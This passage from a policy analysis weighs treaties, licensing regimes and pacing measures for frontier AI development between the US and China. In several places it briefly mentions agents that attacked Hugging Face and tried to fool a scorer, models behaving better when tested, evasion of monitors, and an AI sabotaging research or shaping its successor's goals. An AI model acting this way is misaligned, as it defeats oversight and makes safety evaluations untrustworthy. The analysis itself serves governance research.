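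If the states are evenly matched and the winner takes everything, mutual pausing is stable under the formulas once C reaches about 1.6, and pausing is a state's best choice whatever its rival does once C reaches about 8.9. These figures assume that a small advantage matters a lot. If it matters less, or if the loser keeps something, mutual pausing becomes stable at a lower C.

That is a much easier condition than in the worked example, where at a 15% risk the catastrophe has to be 5.7 times as bad as winning is good. It is easier because a state that pauses in this model can still win, so mutual pausing ends with one of the two holding safe superintelligence. A real moratorium might produce no winner for decades, and nobody knows whether a pause would bring the risk down to zero. The paper's thresholds therefore overstate how readily states would choose a moratorium, though it does show that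 self-interest need not rule one out.

In the same model, a large lead makes it easy for the leader to pause, but a laggard has to fear catastrophe more before it will pause too, because its best hope is to take risks while the leader is careful. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of risky technology races, gives less cause for worry in this case, because a laggard that is not very capable, or only moderately hostile, does not use the risky technology unless it catches up.

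### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman accept the premises of the race argument but conclude that racing is unwise. If superintelligence gave its owner a decisive advantage, China would have reason to attack an American project before it finished. China might not attack if it didn't understand the stakes, but then it wouldn't be racing either, and the United States would have no need to hurry. The United States could try to hide its progress, but a project that needs enormous data centres is difficult to hide. China might also hold off because it expected to win, but then the race would be so close that neither country would have time for safety. Espionage makes this worse, because the United States would lose its lead if China could steal the work, and China would be more tempted to attack if it couldn't.

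Winning the race would also be dangerous. An advantage over every other military implies a very fast jump in AI capability, which would leave engineers little time to adapt their methods of controlling the AI. If they did keep control, the few officials or executives in charge would have the same advantage over their own country as over foreign ones. They could stage a coup, so an American victory might end the liberal democracy it was meant to protect.

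Rendall and colleagues are less sure about war. They find it hard to imagine a nuclear power attacking another over work that looks harmless, and they expect many leaders to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. The danger would grow if one side's AI was visibly and rapidly improving itself. No one can count AI capabilities the way they count missiles, so both sides could also enter a crisis believing they would win.

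In the worked example, p and q can cover a ruinous war as well as loss of control. A government that puts each risk at 5% is past the 1/11 threshold, though neither risk alone would exceed it. The most persuasive part of *The Manhattan Trap* is its argument that anyone who thinks superintelligence is powerful enough to justify a race should also raise their estimate of what the race could destroy.

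Katzke and Futerman argue that states are in a trust dilemma, and that verification could be far from perfect because mutual restraint is so much better than a race. That doesn't follow from their assumptions, because they suppose that a state regards being at a rival's mercy as a worst case, on a par with extinction. If losing is worth −1000 instead of −50, the trust a state needs at risks of 15% and 20% rises from 16% to 87%. In their own illustration, this fear leads the United States to build superintelligence despite seeing a 10% risk of losing control of it, because it sees a 20% chance that China will otherwise build one. Restraint may still be in both states' interest, but each would need good evidence that the other was keeping to it.

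### When states disagree about the risk

All the calculations so far assume that both governments estimate the risks to be the same. Abraham and colleagues list this as a limitation of their model, and it may be the most important one. Suppose one state believes that the risk of catastrophe is 15% if one state races and 20% if both do, while the other believes that these risks are 5% and 10%. The optimistic state races whatever its rival does. The pessimistic state expects this, and by its own estimates it gets −180 if it races and −192.5 if it holds back. So it races too, despite expecting a 20% chance of catastrophe. If it thought that a two-sided race carried a 25% risk, it would hold back, but the optimistic state would still race alone.

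The less worried state determines whether there is a race. When several actors can each take a dangerous step, the least cautious one decides for everybody, which Rendall and colleagues call the "unilateralist's curse." The problem gets worse as more developers gain the capability, because it becomes more likely that at least one of them underestimates the danger.

A pessimistic government can try to persuade an optimistic rival, but its warnings are suspect because it would benefit if the rival stopped. Evidence the optimist can check for itself, such as an experiment it can repeat on its own models, should carry more weight. Alternatively, an agreement could change the optimist's incentives. The optimist expects to gain 45 from racing alone, so the agreement would have to offer concessions worth more than that, threaten a larger penalty, or combine the two.

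Roussel and colleagues think that fear of losing control is rising. They cite the 2023 open letter for a six-month pause, with more than 30,000 signatures, a poll in which 61% of Americans saw AI as a risk to humanity, President Biden's executive order on AI safety, and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in Britain. This is fair evidence about experts and the American public but weaker evidence about governments. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and a treaty would need leaders in both Washington and Beijing to be worried at the same time. Those leaders must also win elections or satisfy rivals at home, which a model with two unified states leaves out.

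Rendall and colleagues recommend that states share research on aligning AI even if they agree on nothing else. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because neither side wanted the other to have an accident. The case for doing the same with AI is good, but sharing could also make restraint harder to sustain. In the worked example, if shared research cut the risks from 15% and 20% to 5% and 10%, a race would be half as dangerous, but mutual restraint would no longer be stable without some penalty for cheating. Sharing would clearly help states that are going to race anyway, but it could restart the race between states that had trusted each other enough to stop.

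## Multilateral control of many developers

Under multilateral control, states can stop racing each other while AI development continues. Every developer has to meet the same safety conditions, so a careful company no longer falls behind a careless one abroad. States agree on standards, national regulators license the developers on their territory, and an international body audits the regulators. A state that fails its audit loses access to foreign markets or to chips. Governments already regulate civil aviation in much this way, but they have built only parts of such a system for AI.

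### One model's path through the system

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) sets out most of the steps. Before starting a training run above the compute threshold at which the rules begin, a company would send its national regulator a description of the training method, the data and the chips. The company would already need a licence, obtained by showing that its systems are secure and that it has obeyed earlier rules. The owner of the data centre would need a licence too, and could lose it by renting chips to an unlicensed company.

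While the model trains, the regulator checks that the work is running on the declared chips. In stricter versions, government specialists also test the model at set intervals. The Hugging Face attack showed that approval before internal use would matter as much as approval before release.

The regulator can then allow release, perhaps on condition that the company keeps the weights on its own servers and prevents certain kinds of further training. If the regulator refuses, the company has to fix the model or abandon it.

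The international body would leave examination of the model to the regulator. Its auditors would visit the regulator from time to time to check whether it had the legal powers and skilled staff to do its job, and whether it had used them. If the regulator had approved dangerous models, the body could withdraw the country's certificate, and other members would stop buying that country's AI products and stop selling it chips. This deters habitual laxity much better than it prevents a single bad decision, because a model whose weights are already public cannot be recalled when an audit finds the mistake a year later.

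The United States has part of the national layer, though it is unclear whether it counts as licensing. The executive order of June 2026 gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). Yet two of the most capable American models went offline worldwide for 18 days that same month because of the US government, according to Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026). By October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) described a "de facto" licensing system. The administration had still not published its framework, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered or whether companies could still share them with foreign governments. A government can evidently block a model when it wants to, but an unpublished rule is a poor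 basis for a shared international one because other states cannot adopt it or check whether Washington is following it.

Governments have so far only asked for international controls. On 22 September 2026, leaders and ministers from 21 countries, together with the European Commission, called for mandatory testing before release. They also asked UN members to consider a new body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that the United States and China did not sign.

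### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries and leave the inspection of companies to national regulators, mainly to protect secrets. An inspector who understands a frontier model well enough to judge it may also learn how to build one, and scholars believe that some states used the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, to pick up technology. A national regulator would keep the company's secrets from foreign officials. Small countries that could not afford a regulator could ask the organization to monitor their companies.

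To earn its certificate, a country would have to license models, the companies that train them, and large data centres. For 2023, the proposal suggests thresholds of 10^24 operations for a model and 1,000 advanced chips for a data centre. The 1,000-chip threshold would now cover many data centres that have nothing to do with frontier AI.

Members would enforce the certificate through trade. They would refuse products made with AI from uncertified countries and could refuse to sell those countries chips. In the stronger version, a country has to write these restrictions into its own law before it can join. International agreements are usually hard to enforce because each member would rather leave punishing violators to others. Here punishment would be automatic, and states would have to organise to prevent it. However, if one of the few very large markets left, others might follow and the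 arrangement could collapse.

A larger gap is that the scheme covers only civilian AI. A government could take a model that its regulator had refused and give it to the defence ministry. The proposal's reasons for this limit are that private companies do most frontier development and that military agreements take longer to reach. Both are true, but they will not reassure a rival worried about military advantage.

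Civil aviation is the closest precedent. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well each state oversees its airlines and publishes the results, but it cannot ground a plane, as national regulators can. The US Federal Aviation Administration can bar a country's airlines from the United States if it finds that the country falls short of the international standards. China and the European Union have related rules, so a country has to regulate its airlines properly if they want to reach the big markets. The UN agency also helps states fix the problems it finds. After it audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train local staff, and the country resolved the problem.

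Trager and colleagues point out that civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, while passenger numbers rose many thousandfold. Better aircraft explain much of the improvement, and the figures don't show how much the audits contributed. Aviation regulators also have an easier job than AI regulators would, because crashes are public, engineers understand how aircraft work, and no state gains a military advantage from unsafe airliners.

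Financial regulation shows that such a system can work without a treaty. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, publishes a list of countries with weak controls, and banks elsewhere become wary of dealing with them. Between 2012 and 2022, the share of countries that complied with its 40 recommendations rose from 36% to 76%. This figure measures changes in the law rather than how much money laundering the rules prevented, so the Task Force also assesses countries against eleven practical outcomes. An AI body would need a similar way to check that its rules work in practice.

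### A treaty with a duty to pause

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a "conditional AI safety treaty" whose members would have to include the United States and China. It would ideally cover military as well as civilian models. Government AI safety institutes, which several countries have set up to test advanced models, would repeatedly examine any model above a compute threshold during its development, with access to its inner workings. The developer would have to convince the institutes that the model did not pose an unacceptable risk. If it could not, its government would have to make it pause.

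Accredited private auditors would check each developer's security and management, and cloud companies would have to identify their customers and report how much compute each one used. The treaty does not exempt an international laboratory, unlike several rival plans that ban companies from frontier development but let a joint laboratory continue.

The proposal lets the institutes set the compute threshold. Other proposals set it between 10^21 and 10^25 operations, though better algorithms would make any of these limits less effective. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model above 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, and President Biden's order required reports on models above 10^26.

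A harder question is which country's institute decides. The American institute might pass an American model that its Chinese counterpart objects to. If either institute can block the model, each country has an obvious motive to block its rival's best work. If only the home institute's decision counts, each country judges its own models without an outside check. Scholefield and colleagues expect institutes to recognise one another's results, since close examination requires security clearances that foreigners are unlikely to get. The British and American institutes have jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but Britain and the United States are close allies.

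China had no official national institute when the proposal appeared, although five Chinese organisations did similar work between them. Testing itself is less of an obstacle. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, from the Geneva security institute GCSP, notes that the Shanghai AI Lab, working with Concordia, requires tests for extreme-risk capabilities before release. The two countries could agree on the tests in advance, so that the pause is triggered by a failed test rather than a rival's opinion.

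### A club of AI powers

*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024), a paper from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, describes an arrangement called "NPT+". The name refers to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which recognises five states as nuclear powers. The other members receive help with nuclear energy, accept IAEA inspections and promise not to build nuclear weapons. Under NPT+, a few powers would likewise keep the most dangerous AI from spreading, agree on norms for using it themselves, and compensate everyone else with a share of the benefits.

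This design requires much less of the leading states than the others. They would control exports of chips and models instead of inspecting one another's laboratories, and goods crossing a border are easier to track than activity inside a country. Cheating would also matter less, just as one more small nuclear power changes the balance of power far less than the first nuclear power did. States can start without a treaty. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 states coordinate arms export controls, is informal, and Emery-Xu and colleagues consider it very successful.

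NPT+ is the weakest form of multilateral control because no member of the club can block another member's model. Whether that is enough depends on whether the danger levels off. Once the United States and the Soviet Union could each retaliate after any attack, extra warheads gained them little, so they could agree to limit the number deployed. If researchers learn to make a class of powerful AI systems reliably safe, and riskier designs offer only slightly more capability, the AI powers may likewise agree to limits. But if each advance keeps bringing a large new advantage and a new risk of catastrophe, a club only reduces the number of countries that can cause one.

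Efforts to limit the spread of nuclear weapons have worked fairly well. Nine states have them, far fewer than many governments feared in the 1960s. Inspectors did miss secret sites in Iraq, which were discovered after the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA then began to consider material from national intelligence services, which it showed to only a few staff members and checked for itself. An AI body could copy that procedure. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty was possible because the established nuclear powers all wanted to stop others from getting the bomb, and an AI body could not copy that shared interest.

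| | Jurisdictional certification | Conditional treaty | NPT+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | Member states and, through them, civilian developers | Member states and all their developers, including military ones | Mainly states outside the club; members accept norms of use |
| What triggers a duty | A large training run or data centre | A training run above the institutes' threshold | An export of chips or models, or a use that the norms forbid |
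| Who can block a model | The national regulator; other states can only keep it out of their markets | The AI safety institutes, with the home government enforcing the pause | Nobody inside the club; exporters can deny chips to outsiders |

### Have major powers ever restricted a weapon they needed?

Emery-Xu and colleagues prefer to build on non-proliferation partly because they find no clear case of major powers agreeing to restrict how they develop a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. If they are right, the United States and China are unlikely to accept verified limits on their own AI.

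The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 looks like a counterexample, because the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain all signed it and it bans developing biological weapons as well as producing and stockpiling them. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the signatories gave up little, because germs could spread to the attacker's own side and nuclear weapons were a better deterrent. British analysts thought that biological weapons had a "negligible additional deterrent effect next to the megaton bomb". The convention has no verification provisions, and the Soviet Union flagrantly violated it.

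The violation weakens part of this reply, because a superpower that ran a vast secret programme for years cannot have thought the weapons worthless. But the violation is still consistent with the claim, because it also means that the convention failed to restrain the signatory that valued the weapons most.

Chemical weapons are a better challenge to the claim. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, the United States and Russia destroyed their declared stockpiles in front of international inspectors. The paper's own chart of governance options lists this convention as a precedent for international verification. The strict claim still holds because both countries could still rely on nuclear and conventional weapons, but they did let inspectors into their military sites.

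The best counterexample may be the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. Battleships were then the main measure of naval power, and five major powers agreed to limit their number and size. The treaty held for over a decade, until Japan withdrew. It did not abolish battleships, though, and the navies shifted some of their effort to cruisers. States could also see what their rivals were building, which will be harder with AI.

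The claim depends heavily on the words "ready substitute", because almost any weapon looks replaceable once states have given it up. Still, the pattern is real. The United States accepted strict limits on missile defences in 1972 and abandoned them when the technology began to look viable. This pattern weakens the case for a halt more than the case for licensing, since licensed developers go on building. Under common rules, the major powers would give up some speed and secrecy but keep the technology, and the naval treaty suggests that they can agree to such limits for a while.

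### Judging whether a model is safe

A licensing system depends on someone being able to tell a safe model from a dangerous one. Britain's AI safety institute has said its evaluations cannot currently certify that a system is safe. The Atlantic Council's *AI is sprinting past human control. Can testing and evaluation catch up?* (2026) likewise argues that frontier AI has exposed the limits of today's testing.

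Even extensive testing cannot rule out rare dangerous behaviour. If testers run 10,000 independent trials and see no dangerous behaviour, they can be 95% confident only that it occurs in fewer than about 3 in 10,000 cases. A company running a million tasks a day could therefore see up to about 300 dangerous failures daily. This estimate assumes that real use resembles the tests and that the model does not behave better when it detects a test. Regulators cannot take the second assumption for granted, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face spent days trying to fool a scorer.

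Tests are more useful for showing that a model lacks an ability. A model that cannot help anyone make a biological weapon is safe in that respect, even if it is misaligned. This argument no longer applies once a model has the ability, as OpenAI's first "Critical" model does for hacking. The regulator then has to judge whether the model will misbehave and whether its safeguards will work, and the science for judging either is immature.

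Regulators could put the burden of proof on developers, as they do in other high-risk industries. The US nuclear regulator, for instance, aims to keep the chance of damage to a reactor's core below 1 in 10,000 per year. No AI developer could honestly give a comparable figure for loss of control, so a strict regulator would in effect impose a halt.

The more practical reply is to regulate developers' conduct. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that states can constrain how companies develop and deploy frontier AI in ways outsiders can verify and audit. An inspector can determine whether a company monitors its agents, even if nobody can prove that the agents are safe. A licence condition could have required the monitors that OpenAI did not run before the Hugging Face attack. Such rules would prevent some accidents at low cost, but they would not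 justify confidence in a model that could evade its monitors.

### Rules that arrive too late

Ho and colleagues doubted in 2023 that an international organisation could keep its standards up to date with AI. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide*, the UN's scientific panel on AI has since warned that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence of a danger is clear. New frontier models now come out only weeks apart, and diplomats rarely reach agreements that quickly.

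States can reduce the problem by putting only the duties in the treaty and letting technical staff set the numbers, such as compute thresholds. Some researchers suggest revising compute thresholds every couple of months, while one draft treaty provides for a meeting at least once a year. Secrecy makes frequent revision difficult. If a company finds a way to train models with a tenth of the compute, the threshold should fall, but explaining the reason to the international body could reveal the discovery to competitors.

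The effect of delay also depends on whether companies need permission before they release a model. If they can release it unless someone objects, a slow regulator lets dangerous models out. Requiring permission is safer, but delays then hold up safe models, and regulators face constant commercial pressure to approve.

### Fairness to the states behind

NPT+ would divide the world into states that may build the most advanced AI and states that may not, which Emery-Xu and colleagues concede is probably unavoidable. The excluded states would bear real economic costs and would try to weaken the rules, as would companies elsewhere that wanted to sell to them. Exclusion could even increase the danger, because a state with too little compute may cut back on safety to keep up.

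Supporters can reply that weaker states also suffer if dangerous AI spreads, and that access to finished models would give them much of the benefit. That might satisfy a country with no prospect of building frontier AI, but it would not satisfy China. American export controls on chips treat China as an outsider, whereas an effective club would have to include it. The United States would therefore have to relax these controls, which are one of its main tools for staying ahead, or its non-proliferation policy would in practice be a policy of denying technology to its chief rival.

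This objection applies much less to certification, because any country that meets the standards can join. The leading states would still want more influence than the others. The IAEA reserves seats on its board for the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology, and Trager and colleagues suggest something similar for AI, while also giving other countries a voice.

### Captured regulators

Regulators may come to serve the companies they oversee, especially when those companies employ most of the experts. In July 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all backed independent testing and an American-led body, but they disagreed about Washington's role (Constantin 2026, *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*). The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* predicted that the industry and the administration would converge on a regulator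 like FINRA, the private organisation that polices American brokers and is funded by them. In October the White House and several leading companies published a voluntary commitment. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono 2026) describes it as a path towards self-regulation.

Licences suit firms that can afford large compliance departments, and a body that depends on its members for money and expertise will find it hard to refuse their most valuable products. Both problems arise even if the companies are sincere, as they may well be.

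Public testers can assess the most serious risks and leave routine checks to private firms. The governing body can also limit the industry's votes. For example, the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber, divides its assembly into environmental, social and economic chambers with equal voting power.

Foreign regulators provide a further check, as the grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX showed. The FAA let Boeing do much of the plane's safety assessment itself, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. China grounded the plane the day after the second crash. Other countries followed, and the FAA grounded it two days after China did. Other states can protect themselves from a captured regulator by refusing to accept its decisions, but this works better for planes, which land in other countries, than for an AI model that a company uses only internally.

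## Slowing development without stopping it

Regulators struggle to keep up when new frontier models appear only weeks apart. Pacing would delay each level of capability, leaving more time to make systems safe. Leicht (2026) prefers pacing to a pause but complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knows what it means in practice. People have used the word for at least four measures: a waiting period before a new model may help build the next, a cap on the compute used for AI research, a delay in training, and a rule that ties each advance in capability to proof of safety.

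### How each measure acts on self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which researchers and AI agents think of improvements, test them in experiments on an AI company's chips, put the best into a training run, and use the resulting model for more research.

A waiting period delays the last step, so research continues for a time with an older model. How much this matters depends on how fast the loop is running. Suppose AI does all the research, and capability C grows in proportion to the capability of the best model that was ready w months ago:

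dC/dt = g · C(t − w)

With a waiting period of length w, capability grows exponentially at a rate λ, where λ = g·e^(−λw) and g is the growth rate without a wait. If capability would double every year without a wait, a two-month wait stretches the doubling time to a little over 13 months. If it would double every month, the same wait stretches the doubling time to two months. A waiting period therefore slows runaway progress much more than slow progress. Amodei, whom Gould and Bostock quote, calls it a "control rod", after the rods that regulate a nuclear reactor.

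In August 2026 the AI Futures Project suggested a longer wait of about nine months, partly to postpone the point at which an AI could sabotage research or shape its successor to share its own goals. A stricter variant, a freeze, would bar companies from using any model above a set capability level for AI research.

A cap on research compute limits the experiments a company can run. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every job on their chips, sort the jobs by whether they improve capabilities, and publish the totals for an independent auditor to check. In their hypothetical example, a company spends 64% of its compute on improving capabilities and 19% on serving customers. With pacing, it spends 19% on capabilities and 51% on customers, which leaves more for safety research and monitoring misuse.

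A formula in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives a rough estimate of the effect. It treats software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where labour includes the work of AI agents. Cutting research compute from 64% to 19% of the total would slow progress by about 42% if labour stayed the same. But agents also need chips, and if they did all the labour and lost chips in the same proportion, progress would slow by 70%.

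A cap set as a share of compute also loosens over time. If the company's total compute grew 2.5-fold a year, then in about 16 months 19% of it would be as much compute as 64% is today. One of the options Westover (2026) suggests in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* is a limit fixed at 10% of companies' compute spending at the end of 2026, which would not rise as they grew.

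Delaying a training run slows the loop least, because researchers keep finding better algorithms and data in the meantime, and the run can use all of them when it starts. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, calls these unused improvements a "software overhang" and warns that they could cause a sudden jump in capability or leak to China before the company has used them. A delay may still be worthwhile for other reasons, such as securing a data centre before it holds model weights worth stealing.

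A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. A rule requiring one before deployment works much like the conditional treaty's duty to pause, except that outside auditors judge the case and a single government could impose the rule. The rule doesn't slow the loop unless the auditors reject the company's case, and then it can stop the loop altogether.

### How the idea spread in 2026

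On 4 June, Anthropic published a report on how much AI was speeding up its own research. It said the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI, and that a worldwide slowdown would "likely be a good thing". It also warned that if only one company stopped, its rivals would race ahead. The Straits Times' headline, *Anthropic calls for global freeze in AI development* (2026), overstated the company's position.

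In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

Amodei asked for a slowdown in his September essay. He thinks one would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks, and studying them would have taught researchers little about controlling stronger ones. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models. He argues that if a slowdown gave companies an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities, and they used that time to work on alignment, the risk of a serious failure would fall greatly.

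Under his plan, evaluators from outside organisations such as METR would first work inside each company, with much the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

Amodei's main rivals backed him quickly. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that companies needed to pace frontier development, and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI wrote "Dario is right", according to Berkowitz (2026), *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*. Musk's company also sells Anthropic a lot of data-centre capacity. Altman promised to let in evaluators too, and said OpenAI need not wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety.

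The evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops. They would report incidents, check whether the company follows its own safety rules, and examine both its finished products and how it trains its models. Some banking supervisors work inside banks in a similar way. Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators, and a White House accord recommends similar steps for the whole industry. Evaluators don't slow development themselves, but they would make it easier for competitors to believe a company that says it is slowing down. Since Anthropic admits them voluntarily, it could end their access.

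For agreements between governments, Amodei ranked the possibilities by difficulty, as ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports:

1. A ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the most feasible.
2. Testing models before release for dangers such as cyberattacks, possibly through a global standards body, would be harder.
3. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement would be harder still.

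He compares the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped missiles but let each side keep its deterrent. He argues that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage. That is true if both sides slow down, but the speed of AI research would be much harder to check than the number of missiles. The ban on narrow uses is feasible partly because it requires so little, and it would not restrict self-improvement.

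In his November essay, Amodei proposes a federal law with mandatory risk assessments, testing by government agencies or licensed organisations, embedded evaluators, a waiting period of 60 to 90 days that an agency could extend, and government powers to control the pace of frontier development. The government could block internal training and use as well as public releases. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the law should let states pass stricter rules and should not shield compliant companies from lawsuits.

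Anthropic itself also adopted the 14-day waiting period as an experiment and delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the weights and improve alignment. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He called it "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

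### How much time the measures would buy

The AI Futures Project has estimated how much each measure would delay more powerful AI. Lifland (2026) gives the figures for the waits and the training delay in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, and Larsen and Dean give a rougher one for the cap.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay in one pretraining run | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities |
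| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research; about 4 weeks until it can automate nearly all white-collar work |
| 60–90-day wait | About 2 months until AI fully automates AI research; about 3.5–5 months until it can automate nearly all white-collar work |
| 15% cap on research compute from January 2027 | About a year until an "intelligence explosion", in which self-improvement becomes extremely fast |

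The estimates for the longer wait assume it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Lifland calls this generous, since Amodei's version covers only models with significantly greater capabilities. The 14-day figures assume the wait stays in force throughout the period of rapid self-improvement. The estimates for both waits are medians of wide ranges, and the group thinks its figure for the training delay is slightly too low. Gould and Bostock's similar estimates come from the same forecasting model, so they are not independent confirmation. If AI speeds up research less than that model assumes, the waits would delay progress less, but there would also be less need for them.

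Amodei wants to gain an extra year or two. On these estimates, a wait of 60 to 90 days would not achieve that, and Anthropic's voluntary steps fall far short. The six-week delay may well be expensive for Anthropic, as Amodei says, because customers could switch to a competitor's newer model, but it gives the rest of the world very little extra time if every researcher keeps working. Of the measures in the table, only the research cap comes close to his aim, and he is less keen on it than the AI Futures Project is.

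### The dispute over caps and safety cases

Amodei favours blocking the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security, rather than capping research compute. Thresholds slow a company only when its work becomes dangerous, while a cap slows harmless and dangerous projects alike. Thresholds also give companies a reason to invest in safety, since better safeguards let them move sooner.

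The AI Futures Project accepts much of this. In August it described a limit on risk as probably the ideal system. Auditors might, for example, require each company to keep the chance of an existential catastrophe below 1% a month. Companies could then gain by choosing safer algorithms, even ones that were ten times less efficient. That example limit is loose, because 1% a month adds up to about 11% a year. The group's main objection is that nobody can yet measure such risks reliably, a problem that any licensing system faces.

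Westover thinks auditors under pressure from companies would probably approve dangerous models. The policy also relies on stopping at the last moment, and the means of stopping may work less well than expected. Spies could steal new algorithms before any model needed approval. A company that promises to stop later is also harder to believe than one that slows down now, so others would be harder to persuade to join.

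The companies' incentives might get worse too. If a model's misbehavior in a test could halt development, a company has a reason not to run the test. Westover also worries that auditors could stop development for too long. Without an agreed way to assess the evidence, this could happen at some companies while auditors at others approve everything.

Caps on capability research are also hard to measure against, because some research is difficult to classify. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably can make it both safer and more useful, so somebody has to decide whether that counts as safety research. Larsen and Dean count any work that improves capabilities as capability research, even if it also improves safety. That makes cheating harder, but it means the cap also limits some of the safety work that pacing is supposed to make time for.

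How much a cap achieves also depends on what has been driving progress. METR attributed 80% of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI itself. Tadepalli argues that the share is below half, because the company would also have given its faster researchers more compute for experiments. If so, extra compute is an important cause of the acceleration, and a cap addresses it directly while a waiting period does not.

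*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that capability research has to slow at all. In its economic model, a regulator can take compute for safety research from customers or from capability research. Taking it from customers, mostly early on, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial risk is lower. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capability research did at most one percentage point better. This conflicts with Larsen and Dean's plan, which would give customers more compute. But Gan's result depends on extra compute reliably producing useful safety knowledge, and much of the case for slowing down rests on doubts that it would.

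In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, two AI Futures Project researchers posting as elifland and romeo (2026) rate caps on R&D compute as about equal to waiting periods before deployment, or slightly better, and would ideally have both. A cap would slow research immediately, while a waiting period would have more effect later. They would support whichever was clearly easier to get adopted. That is sensible, since a long waiting period would be worth more than an ideal cap that governments never impose.

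### Can a country slow down by more than its lead?

Many American officials and technology executives say that any slowdown would help China. A more careful version of the argument is that democracies can delay their progress only by as much as they lead. This is true if China's speed never changes. Suppose the United States leads by seven months, roughly the recent average. If it stops completely, China catches up after seven months. If it works at half speed, China catches up after 14 months. In both cases, American AI is then seven months behind where it would otherwise have been.

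But China would probably slow down too, since slower American progress would give its developers less to copy. If the United States went at half speed and China slowed to three-quarters speed as a result, China would need 28 months to catch up, and the United States would have gained 14 months. The three-quarters figure is only an illustration, but any slowdown in China would increase the time the United States could gain from its lead.

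Parrack (2026) puts more weight on chips in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* The United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Parrack estimates that the company's advantage would let it do research about 1.9 times as fast if the two companies' models were equally capable. It could then slow to a little over half its top speed and still match its counterpart's pace. China might close the present gap by copying, but to get ahead it would have to make its own discoveries with far fewer chips.

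This could go wrong if export controls failed, or if China pooled its chips in one project while American companies divided theirs. Parrack also suggests that pacing might not slow development overall, because failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks or months. That may reassure a government worried about China, but to the extent that it is true, pacing also adds less time before AI becomes dangerous.

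A country that leads in AI can extend its lead as well as use it up by slowing down. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* recommends extending the American lead to allow more time for managing risks. Anthropic's scenarios for the United States and China in 2028 likewise argue that democracies must lead, and call compute the most important ingredient. Amodei accordingly wants to keep export controls on chips while seeking an agreement with China. These aims conflict. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib 2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place.

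The value of a small lead is also unclear. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks how a marginally better model would lead to military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. The claim that a country can slow down only by as much as its lead is therefore too strict. Even so, a lead of months probably cannot give researchers the many years that Lifland thinks they need to make superintelligence safe with high confidence. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious about a deal.

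### Too little, or too convenient?

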